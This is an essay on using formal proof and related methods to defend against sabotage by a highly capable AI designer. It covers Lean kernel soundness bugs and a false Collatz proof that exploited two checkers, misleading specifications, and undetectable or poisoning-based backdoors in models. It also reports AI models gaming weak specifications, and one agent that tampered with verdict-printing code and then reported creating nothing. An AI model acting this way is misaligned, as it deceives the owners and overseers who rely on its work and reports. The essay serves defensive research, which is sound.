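Lean needs a longer kernel partly because of inductive types, which are data types that users define by listing the ways to build their values. When someone defines a list, for example, the kernel works out the rule for proving things about all lists. It also has to reject any definition that would lead to a contradiction. Several of the bugs found in 2026 were in the code that handles inductive types.

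Line counts leave out the software that a kernel relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

### From Rocq to the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq. It also found some in independent Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that owners could protect themselves by using several kernels, because an exploit against one would fail against another.

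On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program inside the same process as the kernel. Owners who receive a proof from a stranger should prevent that anyway, and Lean's recommended tool for this is comparator. It runs the stranger's files in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and confirms that the proof establishes the statement the owner asked for. The bug did not affect people who used comparator.

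Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have long believed this, but nobody had proved it. Lean's official kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a week-old copy of Nanoda.

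On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug, and de Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that this bug did affect comparator users. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable, so the bug was already there when Claude Opus 4.6 searched the official kernel in March.

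### How one proof exploited two unrelated bugs

De Moura's argument holds only if no false proof passes both the official kernel and Nanoda. That seems likely if the two kernels have different bugs, since a proof that exploits a bug in one should contain a step that the other rejects. An attacker cannot get around this by including an exploit for each kernel in the same proof, because each kernel has to accept the whole proof.

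The Collatz proof exploited both bugs with a single expression. The official kernel did not check expressions in one place. Nanoda checked them there but did not detect one kind of mismatch, and the proof put an expression with that mismatch in that place.

*F*₁ and *F*₂ can therefore overlap even when the bugs are unrelated. De Moura's original argument is wrong as a general rule, but a weaker version holds. The attacker needs a bug in each checker, and a single proof has to exploit both. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* makes this point and concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that users keep both checkers up to date. Nanoda's bug had been public for at least a week, and the current version of Nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the bug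 report.

How much a second checker helps depends on how many bugs the designer knows. Suppose the designer knows *k* bugs in each of *n* checkers, and that each additional checker's bug fits the rest of the exploit with probability *c*. The expected number of working combinations is then

*k*ⁿ*c*ⁿ⁻¹.

If *k* is 3 and *c* is 1 in 100, the expected number is 0.09 for two checkers and 0.0027 for three, so a third checker is well worth adding. If *k* is 300 and *c* is unchanged, the expected number is 900 for two checkers and 2,700 for three, so the third adds almost no protection. Nobody knows the real values, but the calculation suggests that extra checkers help most when each one is already nearly sound.

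### More bugs and more checkers

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three more soundness bugs, and one possible one, that Lean's developers found in August. One of the three could have misled people who used comparator without an independent checker.

Flaws outside the kernel can also let a meaningless proof pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem that Lean marked as checked. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a piece of text, and the security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

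In September, Lean's developers fixed three more ways to prove a falsehood, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Independent checking gave a different result for each:

- **An unreliable record of earlier comparisons.** An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this bug, and Nanoda rejected both.
- **A missing check on a type.** Nanoda accepted this false proof as well.
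- **A memory error in Lean's runtime**, the support code for programs written in Lean. This affected the official kernel on computers with at least 18 GB of free memory, but not checkers built without that runtime.

The missing check casts more doubt on the use of several checkers than the Collatz proof did. Kumar's exploit had to combine two different bugs, whereas here the official kernel and Nanoda seem to have had the same bug. Separately written checkers can evidently fail in the same way, just as ordinary programs can.

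After the Collatz proof, the organization that develops Lean promised to invest in more independent kernels. In February, Breitner (2026) had counted five separate checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them. By late November the site listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in languages including Haskell and COBOL. The official kernel and Nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the site's tests, while nine entries accepted at least one. However, the tests can cover only mistakes that people have already thought of.

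The number of entries also overstates how independent the checkers are. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Both kernels had the bug behind the Collatz proof.

### A system that trusts neither its solvers nor its AI agents

Many security analyses rely on solvers, programs that search for answers automatically. A solver that reports an attack can show it, but when a solver reports that no attack exists, people have nothing to inspect unless it also supplies a certificate, like the two-line certificate given earlier for the four clauses.

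Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system that accepts such an answer only if a verified checker approves its certificate. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. For most certificate formats, the agents made two checkers:

1. They wrote a specification in Isabelle, proved that a checker meeting it would be sound, and generated a slow reference checker.
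2. Separate agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool that relies on a solver called z3.
3. The system then required certificates for the answers z3 had given while Verus was verifying the fast checkers, so that nobody had to trust z3.

The system certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16 involved calculations on individual bits, for which the system has only one checker. The packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the results do not show how well the system would handle other people's software. In a separate test with clingo, a solver for a different kind of problem, both checkers accepted the certificates from 15,662 of 15,693 runs.

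The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust for these checkers, while the specifications for a person to review total about 5,100 lines. The Isabelle specification for the simplest format is 26 lines long.

Testing against the new checkers and other references exposed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker misread certain numbers, so it approved a certificate for a different problem from the one in the file. A solver called Sundance ignored some of its instructions and produced a valid proof about the wrong problem, which Philipp's verified checker accepted. A checker must therefore read the original problem itself as well as check the proof.

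Philipp also attacked the system with deliberately planted defects:

| Type of attack | Attempts | Succeeded at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificates | 5 | 0 |
| Errors in translating a program into solver questions | 39 | 0 |
| Changes to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden commands that skip verification | 4 | 2 |
| Tests that check nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Changes to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

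No attack defeated the verified checkers themselves; every successful attack exploited the ordinary code and procedures around them. In one case, a checker correctly rejected a certificate but printed that the certificate was verified. All of these attacks failed after Philipp's fixes, though this is weak evidence that new ones would fail too. Philipp had first asked AI agents to invent their own attacks, but their safety guardrails stopped most of this work. One agent had already tampered with the code that prints the verdict, and then reported that it had created nothing.

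The system still depends on Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the first stages of Verus, some programs that read input files, the specifications and the tools that protect them. It also assumes that the hardware and operating system work correctly. Philipp knows of three bugs in the first stages of Verus that let it verify false claims, but these do not affect the Isabelle checkers. All the agents came from one family of models, so they may have made the same mistakes when writing or reviewing the parts that no proof covers.

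### Checkers that come with their own proofs

Owners can demand a soundness proof for a proof assistant's kernel as well. Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped write, has a proof that covers its machine code as well as its source, because its developers used CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. The certificate checker cake_lpr uses the same compiler. Philipp's Rust checker was about eight times as fast, but its users have to trust the ordinary Rust compiler.

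Mario Carneiro and others hope to give Lean a verified kernel by proving that Lean4Lean follows the rules of Lean's logic. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, inductive types are among the last parts without a proof, especially the nested kind that Kumar's exploit used. A completed proof should rule out such a bug in Lean4Lean, if it states Lean's rules correctly.

Some program still has to check these proofs. Candle's developers used HOL4, another proof assistant, and Carneiro's group is using Lean itself. Adding another checker only raises the question of whether that checker is correct. No system can end the chain by proving itself sound without outside assumptions, because Gödel showed that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

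Even so, each verified checker makes the saboteur's task much harder. A saboteur can attack an unverified checker with any proof, so any exploitable bug is enough. A bug in HOL4 matters to Candle only if it let a mistake through in the proof that Candle is correct. People wrote that proof for an honest purpose before any superhuman designer existed, and later designers cannot change it. This protection disappears if the designer also writes the proof about the checker, as the AI agents did in Philipp's system, because a dishonest agent could then write that proof to exploit a bug in Isabelle.

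### Will the bugs run out?

Optimists reason that a small program with fixed rules can contain only a limited number of bugs. People fix each bug they find and add a test that will catch it if it returns. Verified checkers speed this up by ruling out whole classes of mistakes at once. If this is right, even a superhuman opponent will eventually have no bugs left to find.

Pessimists expect each stronger model to find bugs that the previous one missed. Brossard quotes de Moura's own comment on the Collatz exploit: "This is going to keep happening." Events in 2026 give this view some support. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the official kernel in March and missed a bug that people with newer models were exploiting by July, so its failed search did not show that the kernel was sound. OpenAI's models then found two more kernel bugs after the August fixes.

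Capable searchers would also find a burst of bugs when first examining a program that had a limited number of them, so seven months of data cannot settle the matter. The optimists' case is strongest for very simple checkers. Philipp's two checkers for the simplest format rejected all of the roughly 3,200 bad certificates. The case is weaker for Lean's kernel, which is more complicated and keeps changing, so developers can add new bugs while they remove old ones.

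*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* describes a related $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and that experienced Lean programmers examine for at least 48 hours before anyone discovers it is flawed. Max argues that companies will train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that this will also reward any model that learns to cheat.

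Thomas expects more soundness bugs too, but thinks the Lean community would quickly expose a proof that exploited one. Investigators can export a suspicious proof as plain data and examine it in many ways. For instance, when someone rewrites the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error.

This is a good reason to expect people to catch the next false proof of a famous conjecture. But it relies on somebody being suspicious enough to inspect the proof. A saboteur would rather prove something dull, such as that a file converter never crashes, and few experts would spend two days checking that proof.

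A better test would be to keep one version of a checker unchanged, apart from fixes, and let each new generation of models search it for bugs. Researchers would also plant a few bugs to confirm that the models were searching properly. The optimists' view would gain support if several generations found only the planted bugs. The pessimists would look right if every generation found old bugs that earlier models had missed despite ample computing time. Researchers should run the same test on a verified checker and record whether each new bug was in the proved part or in something assumed without proof.

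Two unrelated teams could also estimate how many bugs remain, with a method ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds *a* bugs, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. For example, if the teams find six and five bugs with three in common, the estimated total is ten. They have found eight between them, so about two remain. However, the estimate would miss bugs that only a much more capable designer could recognize.

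Owners can keep every proof they receive and recheck it whenever a better checker appears. Brossard already advises organizations that use Lean for security to recheck their old proofs with the repaired kernel. A designer cannot revise a proof after delivering it, so to stay undetected, a false proof would have to get past checkers that nobody has written yet. Rechecking may expose the sabotage too late to prevent the first damage, but the owner would then know to stop using the artifact and to distrust everything else from the same designer.

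## Whether people can get the specification right

Even a proof checker with no bugs would accept a harmful program if the specification allowed the harm. Supporters of formal proof reply that a specification is much easier to review than an artifact. It is often much shorter, as in Philipp's system. But a reviewer has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong.

### What a sorting program can get away with

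Suppose an owner wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

The owner can fix this by also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, so that every number appears equally often in both. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the only output that meets both conditions is 1, 2, 3. A designer can no longer make the program return a wrong answer on a secret input, and the owner can know this without reading the program.

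The two conditions still leave a lot open:

- **Running time.** The program could take a second on most lists and a century on one that the designer has chosen. Some proof methods even accept a program that never finishes.
- **Leaks through timing.** The program could pause briefly to signal something about the list.
- **Other effects.** The program could copy the list to another file, unless something confines it.
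- **Ties.** If the program sorts employees by age, those of the same age can appear in any order. Ten of them can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so a dishonest designer could hide almost 22 bits of secret data in the order of their names.

AI models already exploit gaps like the empty list. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and rewarding it mainly when the verifier accepted its work. The model's average reward on new tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum, but some of the gain came from weak specifications. One task required only that the answer not be negative, and the model, without being told to look for loopholes, wrote a program that always returned zero.

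### Where verified software has failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, each of which keeps data consistent across several computers. They found 16:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
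| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The protocols are the hardest part of such systems to get right. Over one year, users of four comparable unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs.

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Users would expect the system to apply each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the code still passed verification. A saboteur could have done the same. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. They then added a comment explaining what the specification leaves out.

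A more recent test gave similar results. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. In April 2026 the blogger removed the proofs and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had Claude run it on semi-random inputs. After 105 million executions, Claude had found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, and the other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could crash that part by listing an enormous size for its contents. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code.

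One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem alone doesn't rule out a program that leaves everything uncompressed. It also doesn't cover most files an attacker would send, since these need not come from lean-zip's compressor. Reviewers have to look for gaps like these in every theorem, including ones that sound complete.

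### When AI writes the specification

People could save a lot of work by having AI systems write specifications as well as programs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, such as a chart that cuts off part of its data.

For each issue, AI agents that could see the known fix wrote a specification, a corrected version of the code in a language that a verifier can check, and a proof. They summarized existing functions with axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and tested the axioms by running the real functions. An issue entered the benchmark only if the corrected code passed verification, the original faulty code failed it, and AI auditors could not find an incorrect program that satisfied the specification.

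Ma and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 resolve the issues without seeing the fixes. The ranges below cover three verification systems.

| What Claude received | Issues resolved, according to hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the project's code | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| Also the location of the fix, but no verifier | 88.2% |
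| Also a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helped considerably, but one that Claude wrote did not. Requiring a proof against Claude's own specification rejected almost none of the fixes that passed the tests. When Claude's only task was to write a specification and a program to go with it, 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the others described some of the required behavior correctly and left out the rest. Even for the issues that Claude resolved, about half of its specifications failed the audit.

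The auditors were AI models too, so these figures are estimates. They also come from honest attempts by a model that newer models have since surpassed. But better models do not necessarily write more faithful specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models a written requirement and code that failed to meet it. For each model, only about a quarter of the resulting specifications correctly exposed the error. The stronger models were mainly better at writing specifications that the verification tool could read.

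Training models to write specifications can help. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to do this for programming puzzles. On 300 new puzzles, 65.7 percent of its first attempts passed a set of tests and AI judges, compared with 57.7 percent for Claude Opus 5. Experts examined 100 specifications that had passed and found mistakes in 10.

### How a specification can mislead

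A dishonest designer who writes the specification can choose its gaps. The designer can write a vacuous specification, which rules out nothing. It may promise only something that is always true, or apply only under conditions that can never hold, such as a list being both empty and not empty. In a long specification, the contradictory conditions could be many pages apart. *SpecRL* (2026) gives vacuous specifications a reward of zero because training could otherwise encourage them by scoring them higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. A designer can also replace the owner's statement with a trivial one of the same name, as *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) illustrates with a problem from a mathematics competition.

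Hidden assumptions are harder to spot. A specification for the sorting program might apply only to lists of fewer than 1,000 numbers, which leaves the program free to do anything with longer ones. The assumption could also be in an axiom, so *FVSpec* (2026), a set of verification problems for AI, records every axiom that a proof uses so that reviewers can look for suspicious ones.

A definition may also not mean what its name suggests. Suppose the specification requires a "rearrangement", but defines this as a list of the same length that contains only numbers from the input. A program could then turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. Some misleading definitions are built into the specification language. *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists such defaults among the common ways a formal statement can differ from its author's intent. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers,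 because natural numbers cannot be negative. A rule that a customer's balance minus a payment must be at least zero would therefore allow any payment.

Experts face the same problem with honest proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI's models proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that the proof applies to a fluid driven by an outside force, while most people who mention "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean a fluid without one. Lean had checked the proof, but mathematicians still had to check that the Lean statement matched the claim.

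### Reading and freezing the specification

One experiment gave discouraging results about whether people can check a specification by reading it carefully. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people short formal rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag. The participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

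Participants were right 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve the rules, so they did well when the rules were sound and badly when some plans would lose. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Most participants were beginners working for small rewards, so professional reviewers might do better, but a saboteur could exploit any tendency to approve.

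People catch mistakes that AI systems miss. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of the theory of machine learning, AI agents repeatedly approved three statements that did not express what the researchers meant. A person found the errors by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. This can be slow. According to Tan, a team of expert mathematicians once took a month to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean.

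Reviewers also need to know that the specification they approved is the one the designer used. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes the Trellis system, in which people review the main statements and definitions first, and the AI agents cannot change them later without another review. Philipp's system protects its specifications in a similar way. This keeps the designer from weakening a specification when the proof gets difficult, but it does not fix one that was wrong from the start.

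### Testing the specification

Reviewers can test a specification by giving the verifier a deliberately wrong program. If the program passes, the specification is too weak. A sorting program that returns an empty list would have immediately exposed the flaw in the first specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and tries to verify what is left. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it altered. Random changes are much less likely to expose a gap that lets a program misbehave on just one secret input.

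Reviewers can cover every input by asking for a proof about the specification itself. For the sorting program, they could ask for a proof that no input has two acceptable outputs. The first specification would fail because it accepts both the empty list and the correctly sorted list. The improved one would pass. Reviewers should also ask for a proof that every permitted input has at least one acceptable output, which exposes some contradictions. These proofs would not show that the one acceptable output is what the owner wanted.

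Another approach is to have several authors write specifications separately and then compare the results. This has an advantage over comparing separately written programs, where a disagreement shows up only if someone runs them on an input for which they differ. A proof that two specifications are equivalent covers every input.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write their own specifications for CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with human-written specifications, and try to prove the two versions equivalent. When they failed, they investigated why. They found flaws in 80 of the human specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted all 80 findings. Earlier random testing had flagged only 18. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flaws, because the agents could often write a program that met the flawed specification.

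In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". For example, someone who wants to say "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" might write "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number". No program can meet the second version when the list is empty.

The comparison has weaknesses. In two cases, the agents proved a pair of specifications equivalent only because no program could satisfy either. In 13 others, both specifications were reasonable readings of an unclear request. Separate authors can also misread an unclear request in the same way.

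Wang and colleagues show how much independence matters. Their AI system wrote two versions of each specification, one that stated what counts as a correct answer and one that a computer could run. Attempts to prove agreement between the two versions exposed errors in only 31 of 3,037 problems (1 percent). An expert who reviewed 300 of them found errors in 21 (7 percent), and in nine of those 21, both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

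An owner who has two specifications can also require the artifact to meet both. A designer who wrote one of them could then exploit only what the other also allows. This works best if a person writes the second specification without seeing the first.

### Where a specification is within reach

Supporters of formal proof have their best evidence in kernels, compilers and cryptography. These programs have to do the same few things for decades, so developers can spend years writing and correcting one specification. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that seL4's developers revised its specification many times before it matched what they intended. The verified code has had an excellent record since then. Even a loose specification can rule out code injection.

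Cryptography has been less straightforward, even though many of its methods have detailed public standards. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had promoted as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in Signal. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) later raised the total to 16 across six projects, with wrong specifications and false axioms among the causes. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* maintains that bugs have appeared in unverified parts while large verified components have stayed free of them. Both sides agree that users need to know exactly which parts the proofs cover.

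Most ordinary software changes too often for anyone to spend years on its specification. Other artifacts have no adequate specification. A drug company could specify a medicine's purity, but nobody can formally specify everything that would make it safe for every patient. People also disagree about what a good policy should achieve, and more skill at writing specifications would not resolve that disagreement. Proof can still protect parts of such work, such as the software that calculates a dose, but a superhuman designer could sabotage the parts that nobody knows how to specify.

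### How to test reviewers against a more skilled author

The error rates in these studies come from honest mistakes, so they do not show how well reviewers would do against a skilled author who wants to mislead them. Researchers could test this directly:

1. Choose a few hundred programming tasks for which experts have already written and checked a specification. The 300 puzzles that Wang and colleagues corrected would be a good start. Keep the expert versions secret from both authors and reviewers.
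2. Have AI models of increasing ability write new specifications, some honest and some misleading. For each misleading one, the model must also supply a harmful program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. Count a misleading specification only if a proof checker accepts that proof and the expert specification rules the program out.
4. Give reviewers the original request and the new specification, but not the harmful program. Record how many misleading specifications they approve and how many honest ones they reject.
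5. Repeat the test with reviewers who have tools for finding counterexamples, and with reviewers who write their own specification first.

The reviewers' tools should stay the same while the authors become more capable. If reviewers still caught nearly all the misleading specifications without rejecting many honest ones, owners would have good reason to accept specifications from a designer somewhat more skilled than themselves. If the catch rate fell with each new generation of models, people would have to write the specifications themselves. The test could not measure gaps that the experts also missed, so reviewers would probably do worse against a real saboteur.

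## Removing flaws without finding them, in programs and in trained models

Nobody knows how to specify a trained neural network completely. It is made up of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network gives good answers on example data. Without a complete specification, the network's owner can't demand a proof that it meets one, and reading the weights reveals little. Some computer scientists therefore try to make backdoors useless without finding them.

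### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In some models, inspection cannot find the flaws even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and then sell these changes to applicants.

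They prove that such a backdoor can stay hidden in two situations. In the first, the bank can run the model but not look inside it. The company can then backdoor any model that sorts inputs into categories. It adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the small details of the input, and the model's decision changes when the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

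If the bank can see all the weights and training data, the proof covers fewer models. Training usually starts from random numbers. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. For a method called random Fourier features, detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices that cryptographers believe are hard. For a simple network with one hidden layer, detecting it would require finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. The backdoor stays hidden even if the company reveals the random numbers it used.

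Modern language models have many layers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend undetectability to a large class of deep networks, with constraints on the first layer, the later layers and the inputs. They also point out that, with the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, an outsider without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the company can with it.

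Other researchers have put a backdoor in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by writing a cryptographic check directly into its weights. They aim to prevent anyone without the key from triggering the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. An owner who searches for bad behavior by trying many inputs would then not find it, although preventing others from triggering a backdoor is different from hiding that it exists.

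### When the saboteur controls only the training labels

Saboteurs can hide less when they have less control over training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data (the answers attached to the examples). The attacker wants the model to learn a secret rule for recognizing triggers. If training can teach the model this rule from labeled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

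Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's backdoored models told triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers determined whether a list was a trigger. The attacker's models memorized many of their training examples, but on new lists neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance.

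The defender still needs examples of triggers, which a careful saboteur will not supply. Kaneko found that an existing search method could produce usable ones when the trigger combined up to about eight secret phrases. With ten phrases, the defender usually failed within the experiment's limit of 10,000 examples.

This result helps more against a dishonest data supplier than against a dishonest designer, who can also choose the random numbers or edit the weights. Further training by the owner doesn't reliably remove a designer's backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

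### Correcting a program with random inputs

The idea of defending against a backdoor without finding it comes from work on ordinary programs. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs, without knowing which ones.

Suppose a program *P* is supposed to compute *f*(*x*) = *ax* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *ax* by *p*. It is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, and a saboteur has chosen them. An owner who wants *f*(*x*) does the following:

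1. Pick a random number *r* from 0 to *p* − 1.
2. Run *P* on *x* + *r* and on *r*, starting again from 0 if *x* + *r* reaches *p*.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first, again modulo *p*.

If both answers are right, the result is *a*(*x* + *r*) − *ar* = *ax*, which is what the owner wanted.

For example, let *a* be 7 and *p* be 101, and suppose the saboteur has made *P* return 36 instead of 35 when *x* is 5. The owner picks *r* = 20. *P* correctly returns 74 for 25 and 39 for 20, and the difference is 35. The owner gets a wrong result only if one of the two inputs is 5, which requires *r* to be 0 or 5, 2 of the 101 possible choices.

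The same reasoning works for any 1 percent of inputs. Taken separately, *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to *p* − 1, so each has a 1 percent chance of being a bad input. A try is therefore wrong at most 2 percent of the time, whatever *x* is. If the owner makes five tries with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, at least three must be wrong for the vote to fail. The chance of that is at most

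10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or less than 0.01 percent. With eleven tries, it is about one in 37 million.

A saboteur normally makes a trigger rare so that tests will miss it. Here, that rarity makes the trigger harmless, because the owner never has to run *P* on the dangerous input itself. The calculation also doesn't depend on the saboteur's skill, because even a superhuman designer who knows the whole method can't predict *r*, provided the owner has a good source of random numbers.

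The owner has to know that *P* is right on most inputs, but can check this without having a correct program to compare it with. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes two tests from the original work. The first picks random *x*₁ and *x*₂ and checks that *P*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) equals *P*(*x*₁) + *P*(*x*₂). A program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would pass this test, so the second checks that adding 1 to the input adds *a* to the output. If *P* nearly always passes both, it is right on most inputs.

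### What self-correction requires

The function must have an algebraic structure that lets its values at random inputs determine its value at the chosen one. Warmbrand lists several such functions, including multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials, and the modular exponentiation that some cryptography relies on. To multiply *x* by *y*, the owner splits each into two random parts, has the program multiply each part of *x* by each part of *y*, and adds the four products. This works even if the program is wrong on one input in 16. A compiler has no known structure of this kind, because nobody can add a random program to the source code and then subtract its effect from the binary.

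*P* must also be a fixed program that doesn't adapt between queries. In the example, a program that remembered its previous input could notice that 25 and 20 differ by 5, and return 75 instead of 74. The owner would then get 36, the saboteur's answer. To prevent this, the owner can restart *P* before every query, or run copies that cannot communicate. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989) treated adaptive programs separately in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*. A program that can read the clock causes a similar problem, because it could pass every test this month and give wrong answers next month.

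### Scrambling a chip's inputs

A hardware Trojan also depends on its trigger reaching it. In 2011 Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed scrambling the data that enters each part of a chip, so that a Trojan never receives the value that would activate it.

The method is simplest for a part that only stores or moves data, such as a memory. A small trusted circuit scrambles each value with a random key by flipping every bit where the key has a 1. With the key 0110, the memory stores the value 1011 as 1101, and the circuit flips the same bits again when the value comes out, which restores 1011. If an attacker sends the trigger value to the memory, the Trojan receives the scrambled value instead. With a 64-bit trigger, each attempt has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance that the scrambled value matches the trigger.

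A part that does calculations can't work on arbitrarily scrambled data. Its designers need an algebraic relationship, as in self-correction, that lets the trusted circuit recover the right result. Waksman and Sethumadhavan also proposed reordering events, in case a particular sequence triggers a Trojan, and regularly resetting the power, in case a Trojan counts down to a set time.

Waksman (2014), in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, argues that it is unreasonable to trust hardware now that it is so complex and its supply chain so global. Scrambling suits this situation because, unlike split manufacturing, it doesn't depend on keeping the circuit secret. It can even work when the saboteur designed the memory, as long as someone else designed the scrambling circuit.

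Scrambling the data stops only Trojans that depend on a trigger it can disrupt. The dopant Trojan that weakens a random-number generator is always active, so it has no trigger to disrupt. The Trojan that Yang and colleagues built is triggered by how often a program switches a particular wire, so scrambling may not stop it.

### Cleaning a model without looking for the backdoor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply random inputs to trained models. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The owner needs a model that is accurate on most inputs, which a modest number of correctly labeled examples can confirm. The correct answers must also follow a pattern of a known type. A saboteur who supplies the model can't change that pattern.

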